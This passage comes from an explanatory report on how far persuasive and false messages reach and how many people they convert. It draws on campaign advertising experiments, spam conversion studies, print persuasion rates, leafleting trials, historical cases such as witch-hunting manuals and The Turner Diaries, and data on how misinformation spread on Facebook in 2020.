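| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

Only the four immediate effects are statistically significant. But the later estimates have standard errors of 1.4 to 3.4 points, so an effect of a point or two could have persisted undetected.

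A few late efforts did succeed. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent letters to those who shared its position, saying that the Republican incumbent did not consistently share it. The letters shifted the vote by about 4 points. Few campaigns can copy this, because it requires an opponent with an unpopular position and a survey, which most voters won't answer.

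### Experiments on political advertisements

Average effects may be small because advertisements work well on some people, or at some times, and badly otherwise. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this during the 2016 presidential campaign. In 29 weeks from March to November, they randomly assigned members of an online panel to watch real campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 participants.

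On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Participants had to watch the advertisements, so inattention can't account for the small effects.

The effects also varied little. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and viewers in closely contested states responded much like viewers elsewhere. The clearest exception was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones. *Errata* later listed eight wrong numbers in the paper. It gives the largest favourable effect in any week as 0.43 scale points and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

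The effects on voting may vary more than the paper's title suggests. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects of different advertisements had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If that is right, an unusually good advertisement might shift voting intentions by 4 or 5 points, at least when people are surveyed a few minutes later. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) argue that campaigns gain from running experiments because it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade, and that the gains go mainly to campaigns rich enough to show the most persuasive ones to large audiences.

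*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect of a whole campaign than tests of single advertisements can. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates.

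This is probably the most direct evidence that a message can reach enormous numbers of people in ordinary life and change very little. But it is a limited test of persuasion, because most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters and nearly half of them asked for money. The estimate for votes is also less precise than the phrase "no detectable effect" implies. On Facebook, the 95% range runs from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 4.2 net votes per 100 people for the party whose advertisements those people mainly saw. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the political impact was minimal at best, but that the advertisements were cheap enough for very small effects to have repaid their cost.

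### Why messages fail

Inattention is the simplest explanation. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, points out that persuasive messages have to compete with too many others for scarce attention. Most people have little time for politics, so they miss or ignore most of what campaigns send them. This surely explains part of why messages persuade less in ordinary life than in survey experiments. It doesn't explain Kalla and Broockman's results, because the canvassers spoke to voters face to face.

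Distrust would instead lower the chance that people accept a message. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and are wary of strangers whose motives they have reason to doubt. Simon also describes a general scepticism towards political messages. But the canvassers in Philadelphia changed many minds even though they were strangers with an obvious motive. Distrust seems to matter most when people already have a reason to resist.

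In a general election, party loyalty gives them one. Kalla and Broockman argue that few Americans now hold views that conflict with their party's, so informing them about a candidate's positions usually confirms the choice they would have made anyway. By election day, voters have also heard the arguments on both sides and kept the ones they care about. This explanation fits the evidence best, since it accounts for the success of the same methods in primaries and for the fading of early gains once the opposing messages arrive. (The television advertisements in Texas lost their effect so quickly that simple forgetting may be a better explanation there.)

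People also choose what to watch, which further reduces the number of possible converts. Budak and colleagues report that Americans who watched extremist YouTube channels tended to have already expressed high levels of racial resentment and hostile sexism. For an audience like this, y_0, the share who would hold the view without the message, is close to 1, so the message would produce few converts even if it persuaded every remaining viewer.

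If party loyalty and opposing messages are the main reasons mass persuasion changes few minds, presidential votes are especially hard to change. A rumour about a new vaccine, or about a candidate nobody has heard of, may face neither obstacle. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about familiar political choices than about unfamiliar claims that nobody contradicts.

### How long effects last and whether they add up

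A message that people forget within days can do little harm on its own, however many people it reaches, unless they act at once. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that some effects last longer. They showed people articles or video clips in the style of Fox News or its liberal rival MSNBC, or non-political material, and questioned them again in later weeks. A Fox article against legalising marijuana still had a detectable effect about two weeks later. People who watched an MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up large technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more companies, on average, than people who watched a cooking clip. A week later the difference was 0.23. Other effects faded until they were undetectable. In the two experiments on technology companies, only 38% and 54% of participants returned for the second survey.

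These results are consistent with the rapid decay in the campaign experiments, because effects probably last longer when no campaign is working to reverse them. Baum and colleagues chose issues that divide politicians within each party, and hardly anyone was running advertisements about breaking up technology companies.

How much of an effect survives determines what years of repetition can do. Suppose a person sees one message a week, each message moves their attitude by one unit, and half of whatever has built up disappears before the next one. The total rises towards a ceiling:

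1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

If people saw one message a week and half of each message's effect survived each week, twenty years of messages would have only twice the effect of a single message. If 90% survived each week, the total would level off at ten times the effect of one message. If part of each effect were permanent, the total would keep growing until people had no further to move. Baum and colleagues cite earlier work on newspaper opinion articles in which effects fell by about half within ten days and then held steady for up to a month. Part of the effect may therefore be permanent, though a month is a short time from which to infer that.

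Testing directly whether effects accumulate is very difficult. In their marijuana experiment, Baum and colleagues gave some people partisan articles in two successive weeks. Their 95% range for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the initial effect of one, which rules out almost nothing. They calculated that even if the second article worked as well as the first, a new experiment would need about 11,000 people in its simplest form, or about 33,000 with every combination of Fox, MSNBC and non-political material. If the second article added only half as much, the experiment would need roughly four times as many people, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. These experiments would still test only two articles, while a regular viewer sees thousands.

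The claim that single-message experiments miss the effect of long repetition is therefore reasonable but mostly untested. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up, and suggest randomising entire campaign strategies. Hewitt and colleagues report research finding that television advertising has small effects per person that accumulate enough to matter in close elections. Coppock and colleagues' finding about closely contested states also suggests that effects can add up, since people there see far more political advertisements, yet one more had about the same effect on them as on anyone else.

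The evidence on the other side comes from Allcott and colleagues' experiment, in which the average Facebook user in the control group saw more than 130 political advertisements over six weeks. Six weeks is too short to settle the question, particularly at the end of a presidential campaign, when most people have made up their minds. Fox News shifted the vote in American towns within a few years of becoming available there, but by less than a percentage point.

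### What averages can hide

An average effect near zero can include a strong effect on a few people. If a message shifts 1% of its audience by 10 percentage points and no one else, the average effect is 0.1 points, which none of these experiments could distinguish from zero. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in the average. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor for supporting a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Kalla and Broockman report that the flyers appeared to win over Black voters and repel white ones, so the canvassers' organisation took many white voters off its list.

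Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, argue that research on averages has missed effects of this kind. For six weeks before the 2016 election, an app recorded the Facebook advertisements that a large sample of Americans saw. The researchers looked for undisclosed advertisements that discouraged voting, for example by calling for a boycott or giving false instructions, and checked official records for who had voted. After adjusting for 35 characteristics, they found that turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who had seen such an advertisement. The gap was 17.3 points among non-white voters in closely contested states who lived in counties where minorities form a majority.

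A 17-point difference would be extraordinary compared with the effect of a doorstep conversation, and there are reasons to doubt it. Sponsors chose whom to target rather than assigning the advertisements at random, and they may have used information about people's likelihood of voting that the adjustment missed. People who saw the suppression advertisements also voted at about the same rate as people who saw no political advertisements, which is hard to explain if the advertisements kept many of them at home. Kim and colleagues themselves advise caution about cause and effect.

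They also convert the average into 4.7 million lost votes nationally, which is 1.86% of roughly the whole American voting-age population of about 250 million. But the effect, if real, applies only to people who saw the advertisements, so the correct calculation would multiply it by the number of people reached.

Even without these figures, a susceptible minority could plausibly exist. Coppock and colleagues compared broad groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, so they would not have detected a group that makes up 1% of the population.

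### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement over whom misinformation reaches depends on how it is defined. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, object that Budak and colleagues define it narrowly, as false claims from unreliable sources. They argue that its effects are much larger if it includes highly partisan content from mainstream outlets. They add that some communities face higher risks than the average suggests, such as immigrants whom governments target with propaganda. Budak and colleagues partly agree. They say that politicians and television spread false claims to broader audiences than the claims would reach online. Although data are scarce outside the United States and Western Europe, they expect people there to see more false content.

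The two views also differ on whether effects seen in experiments appear outside them. Hovland's explanation suggests that effects will be much smaller in ordinary life, but experiments differ from ordinary life in more than forced exposure. Kalla and Broockman note that survey experiments usually take place far from an election and measure opinions immediately. These experiments also tend to measure views on issues, which people change more readily than their vote. A null result on votes therefore doesn't show that the same messages had no effect on beliefs about immigration or vaccines.

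The dispute about AI is over whether it changes the reach or the conversion rate. Simon accepts that the most advanced models can change people's opinions, but points out that participants in a major experiment were paid to talk to them. Outside experiments, people may not start such a conversation, or may dismiss a chatbot they disagree with, as they do politicians and news outlets they dislike. In that case AI would raise the chance that people accept an argument without raising the number who hear it. Those who worry more about scale can reply that many people already talk to chatbots for other reasons, so a company that builds one doesn't have to find an audience.

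Print is a fair comparison if online platforms mainly serve a demand that already existed. Rothschild told Undark that some people want racist or violent material, and that they used to get it from books, films and radio. He accepts that new channels make such material easier to distribute, but he attributes the demand to human nature. People who put more weight on reach think easier distribution is the important change, because it brings the material to people who would never have looked for it. The history of print can help show whether such people change their minds, since books, newspapers and flyers have also reached readers who did not ask for them.

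## How books, newspapers and flyers compare

Printed media differ from online platforms, and from one another, in how many people a message reaches and how many of them it converts. The table gives rough values for a typical book, newspaper, flyer and social media post.

| | Book | Newspaper | Flyer | Online post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Several dollars | A dollar or less | A few cents, plus delivery | Almost nothing |
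| Time to reach most of its audience | Months or years | A day | Hours or days | Hours or days |
| Who decides that a person sees it | The reader | The reader picks the paper, editors pick the stories | The sender | Mostly the platform and the reader's contacts |
| Time a reader spends on it | Hours | Minutes a day, often for years | Seconds or minutes | Seconds |
| What the sender learns | Sales | Sales and letters | Very little | Views, clicks and shares |
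| Passing it on | The owner gives up the copy | The owner gives up the copy | The owner gives up the copy | One tap makes another copy |

The cost of an extra copy determines how choosy a sender has to be. A charity that pays 50 cents for each letter can't afford to write to people who will almost certainly throw it away. Someone who can send a million e-mails for $80 may as well write to everybody, so cheap media tend to reach people who are much harder to convert.

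Readers usually choose a book because its subject interests them, and then spend hours on it, so they should be easier to persuade than people who glance at a flyer on the way to work. But many of them agreed with the book before they opened it, which leaves fewer to convert.

The speed at which content spreads matters most before a decision with a fixed date, such as an election. If a false story about a candidate takes a month to circulate, people who dispute it have a month to answer it, but they can do little about a story that spreads the night before the vote.

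Senders of printed material had ways to learn what worked. Besides Shryer's coded advertisements, DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe experiments from the 1930s in which groups of *Chicago Tribune* subscribers received different advertising inserts with their Sunday papers. An online advertiser can run the same kind of test, see the clicks the same day and spend the rest of the budget on the better version.

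Online media differ most from print in how easily readers can pass a message on. A reader can lend a book to only one person at a time and has to do without it meanwhile, but can share a post with hundreds of people, each of whom can share it again. An online message can therefore reach a huge audience at no further cost to its author, while a flyer seldom reaches many more people than the number of copies printed.

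### Cheap messages and expensive customers

Spam shows what happens to conversion when reach costs almost nothing. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured spam's conversion rate from inside Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected and used to send it. The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed commands to the rest. They changed the links in some of the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website.

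One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The copied site returned an error message when visitors tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. The table covers 26 days of the campaign in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of e-mails addressed |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
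| Delivered to an inbox | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million e-mails. According to anecdotal reports, the retail price of sending spam is a little under $80 per million e-mails. At $80, the campaign would have cost about $27,800, or $993 per sale.

Kanich and colleagues cite rough costs for direct mail of $250 to $1,000 per thousand items, and an average response rate of 2.15%. At that rate, a million letters would bring 21,500 responses and cost $250,000 to $1 million, or about $12 to $47 per response.

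Sending a letter therefore cost about 3,000 times as much as sending an e-mail, even at the lowest postal price. But letters brought about 270,000 times as many responses per message, so each response to the e-mails cost about 85 times as much as a response to a letter. This comparison is rough, but its uncertainties are far too small to close the gap. A response to a letter need not be a sale, and companies that send direct mail usually choose their recipients with some care. The true cost per sale from the e-mails could also be anywhere from about $700 to $1,500, because the estimate is based on only 28 sales.

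The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. Spammers who advertise for somebody else's pharmacy seem to keep about half of the revenue, so anyone who paid the retail price for delivery would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues calculate that that price would have to be 20 times lower for the campaign to make financial sense.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, which suggests that the spam was profitable. The researchers think Storm's operators were advertising for themselves and so did not pay the retail price. The pharmacy e-mails went to almost the same mix of addresses as the e-mails that spread Storm's own malware, which only the operators had a reason to send. Both lists also included addresses that Storm had stolen from infected computers.

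If that is right, the main expense was building and maintaining the network, which the researchers guess cost about as much as two or three good programmers. That expense is roughly the same for a million e-mails as for a billion. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of Storm's activity, and they extrapolate that the whole pharmacy campaign could have brought in $3.5 million a year, or about 36,000 sales. If the programmers had cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), each sale would have cost about $8, which is less than a response to direct mail costs. Someone who owns the means of sending messages, such as a government or company with its own platform, can therefore profit greatly from a weak message that could ruin someone who had to rent them.

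Hardly anyone saw the e-mails, so the tiny conversion rate also doesn't show that people are almost impossible to fool. Mail servers turned away three quarters of the e-mails, and spam filters caught most of the rest. When the researchers sent the same spam to test accounts, about 0.007% of it reached the inbox at Gmail and 0.13% got past a commercial filter. At the 0.13% rate, about 455,000 e-mails from the whole campaign would have reached an inbox, with one sale for every 16,000 of them. Among people who visited the site, 1 in 376 tried to buy something.

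What the message asked for also affected the conversion rate. The malware campaigns told people they needed to download a program to see an electronic greeting card. According to CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the research team's own summary, 1 in 265,000 of the greeting-card e-mails and 1 in 178,000 of an April Fools' Day version led to an infected computer. Those rates are about 50 and 70 times as high as the pharmacy's, so in this case the more harmful message was also the more successful one. The download was free, and people didn't know what they were agreeing to.

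Conversion rates for the same medium can vary enormously. In 2003, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation credited one spammer with about 3,600 sales from ten million e-mails for a herbal stimulant, a rate of 0.036%. This is the best-known earlier figure, though Kanich and colleagues treat it as an anecdote. If it is accurate, he made some 4,500 times as many sales per e-mail as Storm's pharmacy, and at $80 per million e-mails, each sale would have cost him 22 cents. Better filters, warier users and a different product could each explain part of the difference. Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against using their own rates in any other context.

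### How many readers print persuades

Spam and direct-mail figures include people who would have bought the product anyway, whereas persuasion rates exclude them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated persuasion rates for many kinds of message, and the table gives six, four of them for print. The third column shows how much larger a share of people the message reached in the targeted group than in the comparison group.

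| Message | Change in behaviour | Extra share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card about the need to register as a voter, Chicago, 1924 | Registration, 33.0% to 42.0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| One to three mailed cards urging people to vote, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout, 42.2% to 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout, 44.8% to 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
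| A new local newspaper, United States, 1868–1940 | Turnout, 67.0% to 67.8% | 46% | 5.1% |
| Free subscription to the *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote, 56.0% to 67.2% | 92% | 20.0% |
| Fox News on cable, 2000 | Republican vote, 56.0% to 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |

In the same election, canvassing raised turnout by 2.4 points among the households on its list and mail raised it by 0.6 points, a fourfold difference. The gap between their calculated persuasion rates is more than 15-fold, mainly because the calculation counts only the households that canvassers spoke to but assumes that everybody read the mail (third column). If a quarter of recipients had read the mail, its persuasion rate would be about 4%. The persuasion rate for canvassing is also uncertain, since DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated 26.3% from a smaller sample of the same experiment.

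The Chicago card and the New Haven mailings were both printed reminders about voting, but the Chicago card was 13 times as effective. The political scientist Harold Gosnell gave it to 3,000 people and withheld it from 2,700 others. It told people that they had to register, which some of them may not have known. The New Haven cards urged people to vote, which every adult had heard of, and they arrived when households received far more printed matter. Either difference could explain the result, and two experiments 74 years apart are not enough to tell which one does.

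Persuasion rates for other printed messages vary just as widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the rate at 0.6% for adding a woman's photograph to a South African lender's letter, and at 12.2% for a charity's letter to Swiss donors. Enclosing four postcards as a gift raised the charity's rate to 20.6%. Print evidently has no typical persuasion rate, and the request, the recipient and the relationship between sender and recipient seem to matter at least as much as the medium.

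### A newspaper on the doorstep

The subscription figure in the table comes from a randomised experiment that Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) report in *Does the Media Matter?* In one Virginia county, they found 3,347 households that said they received neither of the two main Washington newspapers. About a month before the 2005 election for governor, they gave some of these households ten free weeks of the liberal *Washington Post*, others ten free weeks of the conservative *Washington Times*, and the rest nothing. They interviewed 1,081 people again after the election.

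Among people who said they had voted, the *Post* raised support for the Democratic candidate by 11.2 points. That is far larger than the effects of campaign contact in other general elections, but the 95% range runs from about 2 to 20 points. The *Times* also raised support for the Democrat, by 7.4 points, although it had endorsed the Republican and its coverage leaned the same way. The difference between the two papers' effects could easily be due to chance.

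Gerber and colleagues suggest that the news both papers carried may have mattered more than their slant. Both reported war casualties and political scandals at a bad time for Republicans. The Democrat was also fairly conservative, so the *Times* had less reason to attack him. If they are right, the newspapers changed votes by reporting the news, and a publisher with an agenda might not get the result it wanted. Neither paper had a detectable effect on what people knew about current events or on their stated opinions, which makes the effect on votes harder to explain.

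Free delivery also raised the share of people who said they read a newspaper at least several times a week by only 9 points in the *Post* group and 6 in the *Times* group. Such small increases are hard to reconcile with the effect on votes. The *Post* won the Democrat 7.2 extra votes per 100 people, counting both voters and nonvoters. About 29% of the control group had voted for him, so only six or seven of the nine new regular readers per 100 people would have been left to persuade. Persuading all of them would still have won him fewer than 7.2 extra votes.

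Occasional readers may have changed their votes too, or people may have under-reported their reading. Gerber and colleagues note that some may not have counted a free trial as a subscription, and that about 17% of the *Post* group later paid for a subscription. The true effect on votes may also be smaller than the estimate. The 20% persuasion rate is therefore unreliable in other settings. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a rate of 10.9% from an earlier version of the results by including non-voters.

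Evidence from many more readers suggests that slanted newspapers change few votes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study of newspapers that opened and closed between 1868 and 1940, when many were openly partisan. An extra newspaper raised turnout, but partisan papers had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote. Readers seem to allow for a bias they know about. Another study found that newspaper endorsements moved voters when a paper backed a party it usually opposed, but had no significant effect when it backed its usual side.

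Fox News had a persuasion rate in the same range as the newspapers' but a far larger total effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationally in 2000. Adding the channel to a town's cable service raised the share of residents who watched it for at least half an hour a week by only 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. But the channel was available to about a third of American households, so this small increase still produced a large audience.

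### What leaflets do to diets

Animal advocates hand out leaflets, mostly to students on American campuses. A typical leaflet has 5 to 20 pages, describes conditions on factory farms and asks the reader to eat fewer or no animal products. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Updated Leafleting Intervention Report* says one group, Vegan Outreach, sent out 3.3 million leaflets in 2015, and volunteers and staff handed out about 2.6 million of them.

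The early evidence was encouraging. Vegan Outreach (2014) estimated from a follow-up survey that one in 60 to 100 readers had made a major change to their diet, though it called the estimate highly uncertain. At that rate, if everyone who took a leaflet in 2015 had read it, that year's leaflets would have led to between 26,000 and 43,000 major changes. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities for donors, also thought well of leafleting at the time, but acknowledged that its view was based mainly on one 2012 study and on anecdotes.

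Better evidence reversed that judgement. Animal Charity Evaluators (2017) combined six randomised trials and found no clear effect on how much red meat, poultry, fish, eggs or dairy people ate. For red meat, the 95% range ran from roughly 3% less to 14% more. Most estimates leaned towards people eating more animal products after getting a leaflet, but the organisation gave this little weight because every trial had at least one serious risk of bias. It estimated that a dollar spent on leafleting led to anywhere from 3 fewer farmed animals to 10 more.

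The other trials all relied on what people said they ate, but *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) used purchase records. The researchers gave 685 students at an American college either a Vegan Outreach pamphlet or one about the mistreatment of puppies, then tracked about 200,000 meals in the dining halls. The vegan pamphlet had no detectable effect overall. Men's purchases of poultry and fish fell by 2.4 percentage points that semester, and women bought slightly less beef, but both effects vanished within two months. The researchers doubt that repeating the experiment would produce the same pattern.

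This is good evidence that the average effect is small, but it does not rule out the advocates' estimate. Haile and colleagues could exclude an average change of 1.9 percentage points or more. Students bought meat at about 56% of meals, so if 1 in 60 had given it up completely, the average would have fallen by only 0.9 points, which the trial would probably have missed. A stronger reason to doubt the estimate is that Vegan Outreach based it on a survey of people who got a leaflet, which can't show how many would have changed their diets without one.

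The pamphlet seemed to work better on people who already called themselves vegetarian, thought more about how farms treat animals, or said they were willing to make big changes to their lives. This is weak evidence that receptive readers are easier to convert. The researchers asked about these traits a month after handing out the pamphlets, so the pamphlet may have caused some of the receptive attitudes, and only half the students replied.

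Haile and colleagues point out that leaflets are cheap, so even a tiny effect could justify them. But Animal Charity Evaluators concludes that leafleting is probably less effective than some other ways of helping farmed animals, and that if leaflets do change diets, online advertisements would probably do it for less money. That depends on people paying as much attention to an online advertisement as to a leaflet they have just been handed, and the spam figures are a reason to doubt that they do.

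### Witch-hunting manuals

Researchers can't randomly assign societies to receive a dangerous book, so the evidence on books is mostly historical. The best-documented case is the persecution of witches in early modern Europe. People had believed in witches for centuries, but large-scale hunts began rather abruptly. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) attributes part of the change to printed manuals that contained a new theory of witchcraft and instructions for dealing with it. The most famous was the *Malleus Maleficarum*, from the 1480s.

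A study compared the publication dates of witch-hunting manuals with the dates of witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. Cities were more likely to take up persecution after printers had published the manuals and when neighbouring cities had held trials. The analysis accounted for climate, state strength, religious competition and links between cities.

The order of events fits the theory that the books caused trials, and the adjustments remove some other explanations. But printers published what they expected to sell, so if fear of witches was already growing, it could have led to both the manuals and the trials. The study is much better evidence than a list of judges who owned the *Malleus*, but it still shows only an association between books and trials.

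If the books did cause trials, they did so with a very small audience by modern standards, since few people at the time could read. A manual that persuaded one magistrate could lead to many deaths, because he had the power to act on it. A book could also affect cities where nobody had read it, because trials in one city influenced others nearby. Suppose that every two cities that started holding trials led one more to follow, on average. The total number of persecuting cities would then be twice the number that the books had persuaded directly. If each city led more than one other to follow, trials would keep spreading until there were no new cities left. In either case, counting readers would badly understate the harm.

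### *The Turner Diaries*

*The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel by the neo-Nazi William Luther Pierce about a race war in America, has a similar reputation. Berger (2016) says in *The Turner Legacy* that the novel has inspired more than 200 murders, including the 168 that Timothy McVeigh committed in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, says the number is still rising, and cites a gunman who echoed the novel's language before a racist attack in Florida in 2023.

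A conversion rate based on murders per copy sold would be close to meaningless. Counter Extremism Project's *The Turner Diaries' Ties to Extremists* reports sales of more than 500,000 copies, so 200 murders would be one for every 2,500 copies. But McVeigh's bombing accounts for most of the deaths, so there were far fewer killers than victims. The number of readers is also unknown, because people lend books, resell them and leave them unread.

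Many of the sales also came after the bombing, so they can't help explain why it happened. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Turner Diaries, Other Racist Novels, Inspire Extremist Violence*, the novel wasn't a bestseller at first. It was most popular in 1995, after news reports that police had found pages from it in McVeigh's car.

The largest problem with Berger's count is that it starts with killers and looks for links to the book, so it can't show how many of them would have killed anyway. Robert Mathews, who founded a terrorist group named after one in the novel, was a neo-Nazi and a follower of Pierce. McVeigh admired the book so much that he sold copies at gun shows, but he later said he did not share its racism. A better test would check whether violent extremists were more likely to have read the novel beforehand than peaceful people who held the same views.

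Even so, Mathews's choice of name is strong evidence that the novel shaped what he did. A book can make an attack deadlier by supplying a plan or an example, even if the attacker had already decided on violence, and counting converts would miss that harm.

No researcher could ethically run an experiment to test whether a book leads readers to commit attacks, and the conversion rate may be too low to detect. Suppose 20 of 500,000 readers went on to commit attacks, and 15 of them would have done so without the book. The book would have converted 5 people, or 1 in 100,000. Case histories, despite their weaknesses, are therefore likely to remain the main evidence on such books.

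### Does it matter online if it is already in the library?

One argument for tolerating extreme or dangerous material online is that anyone could already find it in a library, so removing the online copy would achieve nothing. The argument is sound if everyone who would be influenced by the material would have found it anyway.

Evidence from newspapers and television suggests that widely available content often reaches few people. Most people whose cable service included Fox News watched it for less than half an hour a week. When people had a free newspaper delivered every morning, fewer than one in ten became regular readers. Far fewer will travel to a library for a book they may never have heard of. A platform that puts a passage from that book into millions of feeds can therefore reach a huge new audience, even if the book has been available for decades.

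The history of *The Turner Diaries* also shows that availability doesn't determine reach. The book was on sale for 17 years before the Oklahoma City bombing, and then publicity made it far more popular than availability had. If Doten-Snitker and colleagues are right, witch-hunting manuals similarly widened the reach of ideas that were already available in 1450. The Independent describes how printing spread these ideas about witchcraft, which had previously circulated among small groups of religious scholars and local inquisitors.

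A more careful version of the argument is that all this is true but the extra readers don't matter. On this view, the people likely to act on a violent book are those who seek it out, and they will find it with or without a platform, while everyone else will scroll past. The leaflet evidence gives this some support, since the pamphlet seemed to work best on people who were already sympathetic. So does the spam study, in which visitors to the pharmacy site were tens of thousands of times more likely to buy than the average e-mail recipient.

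But people can be receptive to a message without going to look for it. The 28 people who tried to buy pills from the spammers could have found an online pharmacy with a search engine at any time, but at least some probably would not have bought anything that day without the e-mail. Similarly, a lonely and angry man may be very open to a violent ideology that he doesn't know exists.

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether showing the material to people who come across it by chance adds much harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek out a book in libraries and it converts one of them, while a platform shows extracts to 10 million people a year who were not looking for it. If the extracts convert 1 in 2 million, they add five converts a year, and the library argument is badly wrong. If they convert 1 in 100 million, they add one convert every ten years, and the argument is nearly right.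 The lower rate may be more realistic, since people give an extract in a feed only a few seconds of attention, much less than they give a book.

The argument is strongest when the material is already easy to find online. Most people who read a new copy of a text that already appears at the top of search results could have read it elsewhere a minute later. The argument is weakest when a platform starts recommending something that people previously had to search for, even though the text hasn't changed.

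## How many people false and AI-generated content reaches online

Most posts reach very few people, even on a platform where a billion users could see them. A post appears only in the feeds where the platform puts it, usually because its author has followers or somebody reshared it. Some posts do reach huge audiences. For example, more than 50 million people saw a single vaccine story on Facebook. The harm false content can do depends partly on how rare such posts are, and on whether false posts are more or less likely than others to be among them.

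### How few posts reach millions

The most complete data come from Facebook around the 2020 American presidential election. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a study conducted with Meta, examined all of the roughly 1.02 billion posts by American adults that were reshared at least once between July 2020 and the start of February 2021. The 12.1 million posts with 100 or more reshares made up 1.2% of the total but drew 54.5% of the views. About 1.6% of these 12.1 million, or roughly 194,000 posts, passed a million views, which is one in every 5,300 reshared posts. The researchers had detailed data only on posts with at least 100 reshares, so this count leaves out any others that passed a million views. Views include repeat exposures to the same person, so each post would have reached fewer people than its view count.

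A post can reach a large audience when a celebrity or news outlet broadcasts it to millions of followers at once, or when ordinary users pass it from friend to friend. To tell these apart, researchers trace each reshare back to the post it came from and calculate the average number of steps between any two posts in the resulting tree. The average is 1.98 steps if 99 people reshare a post directly from its author, and 33.7 if they reshare it in one long chain, each from the person before.

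Most of the reach on Facebook came from broadcasting, mainly through Pages, the accounts that brands, politicians and media outlets use. Pages had 17,956 followers on average, while ordinary users had 495 friends and were limited to 5,000.

False posts depended much more on users resharing from one another. González-Bailón and colleagues counted a post as misinformation if independent fact-checkers had rated it, or matching content, false. About 114,000 of the 12.1 million posts qualified, and ordinary users had started 89% of them. False posts spread more slowly than other posts with the same number of reshares, and through longer chains with fewer reshares at each step. This conflicts with a well-known 2018 study of Twitter, which reported that false news spread faster than true news.

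False posts were also less likely to reach very large audiences. The table covers posts with at least 100 reshares.

| Type of post | Passed 100,000 views | Passed 1 million views |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from Pages | 24.4% | 1.8% |
| All posts from users | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| False posts from Pages | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| False posts from users | 2.7% | 0.4% |

These percentages imply that roughly 400 to 600 posts that fact-checkers rated false passed a million views in seven months. One post they rated false, a block of text claiming that Kamala Harris supported abortion right up to birth, received 468,000 reshares.

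The number of widely seen false posts is probably higher, because fact-checkers looked at only a small fraction of posts and Meta exempted politicians' own statements on their Pages. But Meta seems to have directed fact-checkers towards Facebook posts that were already spreading, so the false posts they didn't check may have had smaller audiences.

Facebook's rules probably explain much of the difference between false posts and others. It reduced the visibility of Pages that had shared two false posts within 90 days, and of Groups that had shared three, but it did not yet penalise ordinary users in the same way, so false content spread through them instead. Views of widely shared false posts fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election, when Facebook had emergency measures in place. Views rose again in December, after Facebook had withdrawn many of those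 measures.

González-Bailón and colleagues could not prove that moderation caused the fall, and Meta did not give them the details they requested about its emergency measures. But false political content would normally become more common as an election approaches, so moderation is the most plausible explanation. Because the platform was heavily moderated, these figures may be too low for other platforms. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues in which links to lower-quality news sites tended to get more engagement on all seven platforms they examined.

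### Networks of deceptive accounts

In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks of coordinated social media accounts that misled people about who ran them, whether or not their posts were true. Meta had identified 49 such networks that targeted Americans around the election. Thirteen had political or other strategic goals, and the other 36 were run to make money, usually by luring people to websites that earned revenue from their clicks.

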